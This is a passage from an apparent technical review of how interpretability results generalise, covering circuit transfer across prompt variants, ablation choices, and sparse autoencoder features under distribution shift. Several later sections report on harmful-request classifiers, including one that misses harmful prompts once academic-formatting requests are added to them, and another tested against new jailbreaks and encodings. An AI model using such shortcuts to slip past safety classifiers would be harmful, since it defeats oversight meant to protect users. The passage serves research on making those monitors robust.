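Rai and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and selected a separate circuit for each, using 600 prompts for selection and 200 for testing. The tasks were IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then completes "Box D contains the". In sequence completion, it continues a repeated list of names. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

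To test transfer from variant i to variant j, they ran both circuits on the test prompts of variant j and calculated

shortfall = faithfulness of circuit j − faithfulness of circuit i

They counted a failure only when the shortfall was larger than the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts. Comparing the circuit with one selected on variant j is important, because some variants may be hard to capture with any circuit of this size. The results for all 136 pairs were:

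| Task | Variants | Examples of what changed | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 7 | a third person, passive voice, "Person X" for a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | number of objects, position of the object asked about, coloured boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | a third number, "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | length of the pattern to match | 9 | 0 | 0 |
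| All | 32 | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. But 101 of the 136 pairs came from entity binding, so the overall rate mostly reflects that task. Only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways for IOI, while every pair did for sequence completion. Researchers therefore can't assume that a circuit will or won't work on reworded prompts.

The largest drop in faithfulness that Rai and colleagues describe came from changing only which position in a list the question was about. Their prompts listed eight objects in eight boxes ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H" and so on). On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for the first and eighth positions also shared fewer edges (a Jaccard index of 0.41) than circuits for neighbouring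 positions did (0.60 to 0.76). A test with new objects, new box labels and a new sentence pattern would not have revealed this drop if every question was about the first object.

One-way transfer was the most common result. Rai and colleagues suggest that one circuit may contain everything the other variant needs, or that the two mechanisms may overlap only in part. An example from addition fits the first explanation. A circuit they selected on mostly three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, while one selected on two-number sums worked only on two-number sums. Selecting circuits on the harder variant may therefore help, though this would still not cover every change of wording.

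Edge overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way, so it didn't distinguish them. It was lower, at 0.45, for the seven pairs that failed in both directions, but still far above the index of about 0.03 expected for two random selections of 5% of the edges. Researchers need to run a circuit on the new prompts to find out whether it works there, and even then a failure may mean that the network handles those prompts differently.

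### Broader data can hide two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues show the drawback of fixing a circuit that fails on new variants by including those variants when selecting it. They selected circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on addition, on entity binding and on an equal mixture of the two, using 600 prompts per dataset and keeping 5% of the edges in each circuit.

| Circuit selected on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
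|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Each of the two separate circuits barely worked on the other's task, yet the circuit from the mixture did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for it. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task would have seen an average score of 0.81, which meets the usual target of 80%, and could not have told from that score that there were two mechanisms.

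Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both the addition and entity-binding circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore largely a union of parts of the other two, and the 5% budget was large enough to hold both mechanisms. It contains only about 43% of the edges in the addition circuit, which is the same size, but is just as faithful on addition, so more than half of the addition circuit's edges were unnecessary for that score.

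Whether this matters depends on what the researcher claims. The mixed circuit is good evidence that these edges are enough for both kinds of prompt, but it would be wrong to describe them as one algorithm. Researchers can catch that mistake by selecting a circuit on each part of the data and testing it on the other parts, but not by testing on held-out data from the same mixture.

This requires the researcher to know what the parts are, so Rai and colleagues also tried to find them automatically, by grouping prompts with similar edge scores before averaging. For all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the groups largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, circuits from different groups clearly worked on different variants, while random groups produced any such boundary in only two. For the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than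 random grouping. The researchers set the number of groups to the known number of variants, which someone studying a new task wouldn't know. The method seems useful for suggesting large differences, but finding a single group is weak evidence that there is a single mechanism.

### Templates that use different edges

Wu and colleagues looked for such differences between individual prompts. One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement, where "The book on the table" takes a singular verb and "The books on the table" a plural one. They selected a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from different templates, then compared the circuits. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

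They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task has endlessly many possible templates. They also warn against using circuits to control models. In one case, they used one prompt to select a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs. When they patched it into the processing of another prompt, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

The evidence supports the warning better than the general conclusion. A task with endlessly many templates needn't have endlessly many circuits, and the agreement templates formed just two groups. If new templates usually fall into known groups, a small set of circuits could cover most of a task. Researchers could test this by holding out whole templates and checking whether a circuit from an existing group works on each. Low overlap between two templates' circuits isn't enough to show that the templates need separate circuits,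 because different sets of edges can support the same behaviour.

Wu and colleagues also asked whether networks with few non-zero weights would use the same circuit for more templates. In sparser models, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, and for one of the two tasks the increase was similar. The networks may just be reusing the few connections they have, so this is little evidence that they have merged several mechanisms into one.

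Faithfulness scores on individual prompts can also mislead because faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full network's effect, which is close to zero on some prompts. Wu and colleagues give this explanation for extreme values on one agreement prompt, where a circuit of 31 edges had a faithfulness 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, but a larger circuit was around 80 away. Suppose the full network's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21. Faithfulness is then 21, although the two effects differ by only 0.2. If a new template contains many prompts on which the network has only a weak preference, a circuit can seem to fail there for this reason. Reporting the difference between the two effects as well would show whether this has happened.

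### Unseen names and templates

The MIB benchmark, whose IOI test holds out both names and templates, gives a more encouraging picture. Its scores are average gaps between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. The competition that Arad and colleagues describe used the private test set. Its IOI scores included:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
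| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Competition entry that filters unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Competition entry that scores whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | not entered | not entered |

EAP-IG's circuits, with scores of 0.01 to 0.04, seem to generalise almost perfectly to new names and templates, whereas most of Rai and colleagues' IOI circuits failed on at least one other variant. This may partly be because MIB's prompts changed less. In a typical MIB prompt, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and the model has to say whom Nick then offers a nail. The words are new, but there are still two people and a gift, while Rai and colleagues' variants add a third person or turn the sentence into the passive. MIB's training prompts also mix several templates, and the mixture experiment shows that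 a circuit from mixed data can cover several mechanisms.

MIB's averaging over circuit sizes also makes the scores look better. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the edges and calculates the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so a perfect score is 0. Half of that area's width lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, where a circuit is hardly a simplification. Suppose a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 2% and of 1 from 5% upwards. The method would score about 0.03, although all its small circuits were useless. The score serves its purpose of ranking methods, but a researcher who wants to know whether a particular small circuit generalises has to look at faithfulness at that size.

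Scores were worse on prompts that don't come from templates. On a set of difficult school science questions, the best method that Mueller and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.18, and EAP-IG scored 0.22. These questions vary in subject and wording, so they have less in common for a circuit to rely on. They are also hard for the model, which gets 21% of them wrong, compared with 7% on an easier set of science questions where EAP-IG scored 0.11. The scores therefore don't isolate the effect of varied wording.

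The competition also showed that a *method* may not generalise from one network to another. The entry that scores whole paths through the network did as well as any on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen it scored little better than random edges. The other entry in the table drops edges whose scores change sign between resamples of the training prompts. Arad and colleagues suggest this may exclude components with strong but inconsistent effects. This entry was among the best on IOI, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it did worse than EAP-IG, scoring 0.45 against 0.14. That task has only 110 training questions and 50 private test questions, which may be too few for reliable filtering.

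### A new way of ablating

All these scores depend on what the researcher puts in place of the activations outside the circuit. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of selection methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite this as a reason to report several scores for each circuit. Their library, CircuitKIT, runs two kinds of ablation on the components outside the circuit. One moves their activations towards the values they take on the altered prompt, and the other sets the components to zero.

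One study used EAP-IG to select circuits for IOI and Greater-Than in six models with between 124 million and 2.8 billion parameters. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with activations from altered prompts, faithfulness was at least 0.91 in all twelve cases. When they were replaced with zeros, it ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. The IOI circuit in Gemma-2-2B scored 1.00 with altered prompts and 0.24 with zeros, while the one in Phi-2 scored 0.98 with altered prompts and 1.00 with zeros. Both tests used the same circuits, and a researcher who ran only the altered-prompt test would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

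Both ablations have limitations. Setting components to zero can put the rest of the network into a state that no prompt produces. Altered prompts avoid the most extreme of these states, but they leave in place everything the two prompts have in common. If only one name differs, the components outside the circuit still carry the information that the sentence is about people and a gift. The test then shows only what accounts for the *difference* between the prompts. Mueller and colleagues similarly point out that if the altered prompt in IOI contains a random third name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. A claim about a circuit should therefore state which ablation was used, and a claim that the circuit can do the task alone needs an ablation that removes more information.

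Seth and colleagues give an example where this distinction matters for safety. They selected a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from altered prompts, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When they were replaced with zeros, its faithfulness was −2.61, meaning that the circuit favoured complying with harmful requests more strongly than the full model favoured complying with harmless ones. The circuit evidently relied on the rest of the network to refuse.

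Agreement under one ablation also doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges. Mueller and colleagues tested this on a small model that they had trained to carry out IOI with a known circuit, using AUC to measure how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. EAP scored 0.78 when it ablated with average activations and 0.73 with altered prompts, although altered prompts had given far better faithfulness on GPT-2 small. Measuring each edge's effect exactly gave one of the best faithfulness scores on GPT-2 small, but an AUC of only 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. These results are a reason to doubt that the most faithful circuit must be the most accurate, although they ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, and a model built around a known circuit may differ from an ordinary one.

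### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness is a good way to choose between circuits of the same size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of 100 prompts and its behaviour on a separate held-out set of 100. Faithfulness was how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. Held-out behaviour was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for Greater-Than, how often it gave a valid answer. A pair of circuits is *misranked* if the one with higher faithfulness has worse held-out behaviour.

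The circuits came from four selection methods, each run up to 30 times on IOI, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation and completing acronyms. Besides EAP and EAP-IG, they used ACDC, which removes edges one by one if little changes without them, and Edge-SP, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. For the behaviour test, they always ablated with activations from other prompts. For faithfulness, they tried both this ablation and zeros, among others. The average loss in the table is the difference in held-out behaviour over the misranked pairs:

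| Selection method | Same ablation: pairs misranked | Average loss (points) | Zeros: pairs misranked | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

When both measurements used the same ablation, faithfulness usually picked the better circuit, and when it picked the worse one, the loss was small. A loss of one point is about one prompt in the test set of 100. Some disagreement between the measurements is also expected, because a small change in the probabilities can change the top answer while a larger one can leave it the same.

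With zeros, choosing by faithfulness was little better than chance, and for Edge-SP a wrong choice lost 11.75 points on average. This figure comes from comparing two kinds of ablation, so it shows that a circuit that looks good with zeros can do much worse with activations from other prompts. Because both measurements disturb the network, the figure doesn't show which of the two circuits is closer to what the undisturbed network does. Geng and colleagues treat the behaviour test as a minimum requirement for a good circuit, and their result is best read as a failure to generalise from one ablation to another.

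They attribute the failures to the unusual inputs that edges inside the circuit receive once everything around them has changed. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside both circuits. For 96 of the pairs, at least one restoration made faithfulness favour the better circuit, both on the prompts used for the search and on held-out ones. Some of these successes are unsurprising, because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair and the largest restored about 80% of the groups of signals. But for 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. This suggests that many circuits depend on a few outside signals, which perhaps belong in the circuit.

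### Tests of stability and transfer

Besides the two ablations, CircuitKIT has tests that repeat the selection or change the prompts. The stability test selects a circuit on several random samples and measures how much the results overlap. Over three samples, Seth and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.80 to 0.92 across the six models and two tasks. But these circuits kept about 70% of the components, and two random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.54. The selection is therefore clearly more stable than chance, but part of the overlap is due to the circuits' size. The samples also come from the same task data, so a circuit can be perfectly stable and still fail on a new template.

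A stable circuit can also differ from the one that another method finds. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the top 15 components from EAP-IG included 9 of the 15 attention heads that the comparison used as the known circuit. CD-T found none of these heads because it mostly chose MLPs, yet its circuit had a faithfulness of 0.89 with altered prompts and 1.00 with zeros. The known circuit lists only attention heads, so the MLPs may be part of the same mechanism. But faithfulness scores alone wouldn't have shown that the two methods chose such different components.

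CircuitKIT can test a circuit on reworded prompts by paraphrasing them, adding an irrelevant sentence, or swapping names and roles, and then comparing the circuit's score with its score on the original prompts. The refusal circuit's score stayed the same when the requests were paraphrased and changed by only 0.05 when roles were swapped. However, these results cover only mild changes, because CircuitKIT rejected rewordings that changed a prompt's length, which excludes many natural ways to rephrase a request.

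The transfer test runs a circuit on a related task without selecting it again. For IOI, the related task is a version with two sentences of context. One form of the score is

transfer = faithfulness on the new task / faithfulness on the original task

A circuit whose score falls from 0.9 on the original task to 0.45 on the new one gets a ratio of 0.5. But a circuit that scores 0.4 on both tasks gets a ratio of 1, although it captures less than half of the behaviour on either. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the two scores. It also doesn't include a comparison with a circuit selected on the new prompts, as Rai and colleagues did. Without that comparison, a low ratio could just mean that the new task needs a larger circuit.

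CircuitKIT can test every circuit on every task and put the scores in a grid. A researcher could do the same for variants of one task. For addition, the grid would show how a circuit selected on two-number sums performs on three-number sums and on sums written in words, compared with the circuits selected on those prompts. If it scored as well as the other circuits on their own prompts, the researcher could reasonably call it a circuit for addition, at least for those kinds of sum and the kind of ablation used.

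## What should a sparse dictionary generalise to?

Researchers select a circuit for a specific task, but they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without a target task and only afterwards use labelled prompts to pick features for a concept. Training the SAE and picking features go wrong in different ways, so each step needs its own held-out data.

### The two fits

An SAE rebuilds an activation x from its feature values z₁, z₂ and so on as

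x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ...

where each d is the direction of one feature and b is a constant. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss, averaged over the tokens of the corpus:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + ...)

Here λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser list of values. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest values.

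For the second fit, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, averaged each feature's activation over the training prompts that contain a concept and over those that don't. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference between the two averages and trained a linear classifier on them. They selected these features from dictionaries that held between 16,000 and a million.

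### Fresh text from the same corpus

Researchers usually judge the first fit by two measures. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

The other is the rise in the model's own loss when x̂ replaces x, which shows how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Many papers convert this rise into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

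loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Computing these measures on unseen tokens from the training corpus amounts to a random split. The new text has the same vocabulary, topics and formats in the same proportions, and an SAE trained on hundreds of millions of tokens is unlikely to have memorised individual tokens. The measures are also averages, so rare features hardly affect them. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, deleting it doesn't change the other 99,999 reconstructions.

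Korznikov and colleagues built activations from known features and showed that an SAE can score well on average while missing most of those features. Each activation was a 100-dimensional sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. More data from the same generator would contain the rare features just as rarely, so testing on it wouldn't reveal that the SAEs had missed them.

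The corpus also determines how a dictionary divides up concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the best dictionary for a dataset must meet. One is that no feature is active only while another is active. This helps to explain why a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in a small dictionary splits into separate features for base64 digits and base64 letters in a larger one. Dorrell reports that real SAEs meet the conditions on their training data and increasingly fail them as the test data becomes less like it. In fresh text from the same corpus, the same concepts occur together, so testing on it can't show whether the division suits other text.

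### From web text to chat

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, ran an early test on a new corpus. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small chat model. Each had 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens, but one learned from the Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other from real conversations with chatbots. They then tested both SAEs on both corpora:

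| Trained on | Tested on | Explained variance | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 0.390 | 96.2% |
| Web text | Chat | 75.4% | 0.502 | 95.1% |
| Web text | Web text | 80.8% | 0.280 | 97.1% |
| Chat | Web text | 74.2% | 0.616 | 93.7% |

The rise in loss when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation is more informative than loss recovered. On web text, this rise was more than twice as large with the chat SAE as with the SAE trained on web text. Loss recovered makes the shift look harmless because its baseline sets the activation to zero, which raises the loss by about 10, and almost any reconstruction is better than that.

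The difference for a particular concept is larger than the rise in loss suggests. Kissane and colleagues took the *refusal direction*, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and tried to rebuild it from a few features. They needed more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to do better than with one from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's top feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, while the web-text SAE's second feature was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Removing the direction of the chat SAE's best refusal feature from the model's activations also suppressed refusals more than removing the direction of the web-text SAE's best one.

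This is probably because harmful instructions are rare on the web, so a dictionary of limited size gains little by giving them a feature. An SAE trained on the base model's activations with chat data also reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations with web text, so here the corpus mattered more than whether the model was base or chat. The study covers one small model and one SAE per corpus.

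Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric explanation. A model's activations on a given kind of text vary mostly within a subspace, and a change of text, such as a new language, rotates that subspace away from the dictionary's main directions. They prove that the extra reconstruction error lies between two multiples of the squared distance between the subspaces. In two dimensions, if the dictionary covers only the horizontal axis and the new activations lie on a line 30 degrees from it, the dictionary loses sin²(30°), or 25%, of their squared length. The proof concerns a simplified dictionary. A real one has more features than the activation has dimensions and can represent every direction, so the difficulty is finding a *sparse* combination of features that reconstructs the activation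 well.

Lim and colleagues also propose a repair that needs only unlabelled activations from the new domain. It rotates the dictionary towards the new subspace and refits the feature directions, without changing which features each input activates or how strongly. They report that this does at least as well as retraining on the new domain, measured by the features' effect on the model's output. But a feature that is inactive on French text stays inactive after the repair. The repair also uses the new-domain text as training data, so a fair test needs further text from that domain.

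### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The same questions arise for *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. Researchers use them to draw *attribution graphs*, which trace how features lead to the model's answer on one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the method replaces each MLP with its transcoder and adds an error term equal to the difference between their outputs. The replacement model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

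Agreement with the model on the original prompt is therefore guaranteed, so it isn't evidence for the graph. Checking the transcoders on the kind of prompt under study gives some evidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) does this with 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task and each model size. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's 98.7% of the time. This is a useful test of the first fit in that domain, since the study didn't train the transcoders on its own prompts, but it doesn't test whether the graph for one prompt describes how the model handles another.

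### Features as classifiers on shifted data

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them might be expected to transfer better than a plain probe, which can use every direction in the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes/no datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. They first tested whether adding SAE classifiers would help someone who already had five standard kinds of probe and chose between methods by validation score. With plenty of balanced training data, this person would choose the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would fall slightly. SAEs also gave no advantage when samples were small, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

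For eight of the concepts, they then tested on 300 prompts from a shifted distribution. Three sets were in another language, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters, and two were hard versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Plain probes again did better on average than SAE classifiers.

A single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 on French text. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and not active at all on the French one. To check whether irrelevant features had caused the SAE classifiers' losses, they also had a language model rank the top eight features by relevance and dropped the lowest. On this task, keeping only the most relevant feature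 raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024, far less than the shift had lowered it.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the claim, because the feature detects the English phrase well but the concept of a living room badly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and found some features that responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Researchers therefore have to run the translation test on each feature, and the test has to include examples where the concept is present. As *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out, a low rate of false alarms on unfamiliar inputs doesn't show that a feature detects its concept there. For example, the "living room" feature would make no errors on French text that doesn't mention living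 rooms.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test prompts also used new jailbreaks and new ways of making a harmful text innocuous, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. A plain linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this shifted set. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the shifted set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the plain probe.

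Smith and colleagues also separated the two fits by training a plain probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, so that picking features played no part. This lowered AUC by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones. The first fit, the SAE's, had discarded information about harmful intent that was almost irrelevant on familiar prompts but mattered much more on shifted ones. They suggest other possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and a dictionary may contain features for misleading cues as readily as for the real ones.

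Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect requests related to biological weapons, then tested them on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. The classifier based on features had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for one based on raw activations. On prompts written by people, the classifier based on raw activations did slightly better.

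The three studies differ in what was new to each fit:

| Study | Dictionary's training text | Shifted test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | general text | translations, altered names, harder items | plain probes better on average |
| Smith and colleagues | general text, in some runs with added chat | new datasets and jailbreaks | plain probes better |
| Bricken and colleagues | a mix with extra biology text | translations and encodings | features better |

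In the Anthropic study, the dictionary's training data already covered the subject, so mainly the second fit was tested on something new. The baseline may also have been weak. Bricken and colleagues took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt and did the same for each coordinate of the raw activations, though there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled SAE features this way, the share of datasets on which SAEs beat plain probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the plain probes could also learn which tokens to use. They didn't have Anthropic's data, so a weak baseline is only a possible explanation of the difference between the two studies' results.

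Heindrich and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features that track whether a question is answerable. Plain probes again did better than SAE features within a domain, and the SAE features transferred inconsistently to other domains. The combined evidence gives little support to the idea that sparse features generalise better by default.

### New combinations of familiar features

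An SAE can also fail when every concept in the input appeared in its training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example using synthetic data with three underlying factors. The training data pair factor 1 with 2 and factor 2 with 3, while the test data pair 1 with 3. The SAE fails on this new combination even when it learns from the true factor values.

For example, suppose the activation has two numbers, and factors 1, 2 and 3 add (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) to it. An SAE's encoder computes a weighted sum for each feature and replaces negative results with zero. It can detect factor 1 by using the first number as the weighted sum. The output then equals the amount of factor 1 for any combination of factors 1 and 2, and is correctly zero for factors 2 and 3 together. But one unit each of factors 1 and 3 gives (0, −1), so the detector outputs 0 even though factor 1 is present.

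The information is still there, and *sparse coding*, which searches separately for the sparsest combination that explains each input, would find one unit of each factor. The paper reports that sparse coding recovers the factors where the SAE fails. So a failure on new data can come from the SAE's quick encoder even when the network represents the concept as before. To test for this failure, researchers would hold out *pairs* of concepts, such as a topic and a language that never occur together in the training text.

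### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

An untrained network is a useful control for SAEs, as it was for alignment maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In one version they redrew every weight, keeping each weight matrix's mean and variance. In another they kept the trained word vectors and redrew the rest. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word vector, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

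To score each feature, a language model described it in words and then used the description to tell texts with the right tokens marked from texts with the wrong ones marked. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower. The rise in the model's loss from inserting the SAE was not useful for comparing them, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

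One measure did separate them. Heap and colleagues took the texts on which a feature was most active and calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature active only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed lower in random ones, which means the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

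This explains the similar scores. A random network still gives each token a consistent activation, an SAE can find it, and "active on the word dog" is an easy description to verify. Held-out text from the same corpus contains the same words, so these features pass there too. Probes on untrained LSTMs succeeded for much the same reason in experiments by Zhang and Bowman. A test that expresses the concept in other words should better distinguish trained networks from random ones. We wouldn't expect a feature for one English token in a random network to respond to the token's French translation, but some features in trained networks do. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still learn something from trained networks, but these average scores can't show whether they do.

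Korznikov and colleagues reversed the control by keeping the network trained and making part of the dictionary random. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, and another fixed the weights that decide when each feature is active. A third let the directions move, but by no more than about 37 degrees from a random start. Across several types of SAE on real language models, they summarise the scores as follows:

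| Measure | Partly random dictionaries | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute, as in RAVEL | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random dictionaries still learned their other weights, and 37 degrees leaves room for real learning. Even so, a fully trained SAE that scores 0.72 on classification does only slightly better than a dictionary with much less freedom to find the network's own features.

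### Can a method without labels memorise?

SAEs are trained without labels, so unlike probes, they can't memorise which training prompts are labelled harmful. But researchers use labels when they pick features afterwards, and with so many features, some will match the labels by luck. Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 features, each active on a random half of the prompts, and a researcher has 16 labelled prompts. Each feature has a 2/2¹⁶ chance of matching the labels perfectly or being their exact opposite, so about four features will do so by chance. Real features are active less often and overlap more, so the number would differ, but the same risk remains.

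Features that match a label by chance are easy to catch. They score 50% on new prompts, even under a random split, and they practically disappear with a thousand labelled examples. Features that follow a shortcut are harder to catch because they can be accurate on every prompt from the same source. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. It was active mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

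Bricken and colleagues found a similar feature in their weapons classifier. It was active on instructions about academic formatting and counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. Several of their held-out datasets had the same correlation between formatting instructions and harmless prompts, so removing the feature lowered the scores on them. When they added formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier classified almost all of them as harmless. The classifier based on raw activations failed in the same way, so both had learned the shortcut from the labelled data.

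Even when a dictionary is fitted without labels, its features also depend on the random weights it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe something real, but it should reappear in a second run before it is claimed to be one of the network's basic units.

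Features can still help a researcher choose the held-out data. The formatting feature revealed a shortcut that Bricken and colleagues hadn't anticipated. When they instead searched the most heavily weighted coordinates of the raw activations, they found polite phrases such as "thanks for help", which fooled the classifiers far less often when added to harmful prompts. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find the full-stop shortcut without an SAE, by running a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it was most active. With either method, the researcher can then write test prompts that contain the shortcut or the concept but not both.

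## What should a description in words generalise to?

Researchers usually read a feature's label, such as "song titles", rather than its direction or its list of activations. A language model writes the label after seeing the texts that activate the feature most. The label implies which other texts will activate the feature, so researchers have to test it on texts that the labelling model didn't see. Some newer methods train a language model to describe an activation directly, without using features. Such a model can often give a correct description by working out what the input text was and guessing the rest.

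### Scoring a label

Bills and colleagues (2023) scored labels with a second language model, the *simulator*. It receives the label and a new excerpt, but not the activations, and predicts how active the feature is at each token. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives a simpler variant that asks for one number from 0 to 10 for each text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use the token-by-token version and write the score as

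score(label) = average over excerpts of corr(true activations, predicted activations)

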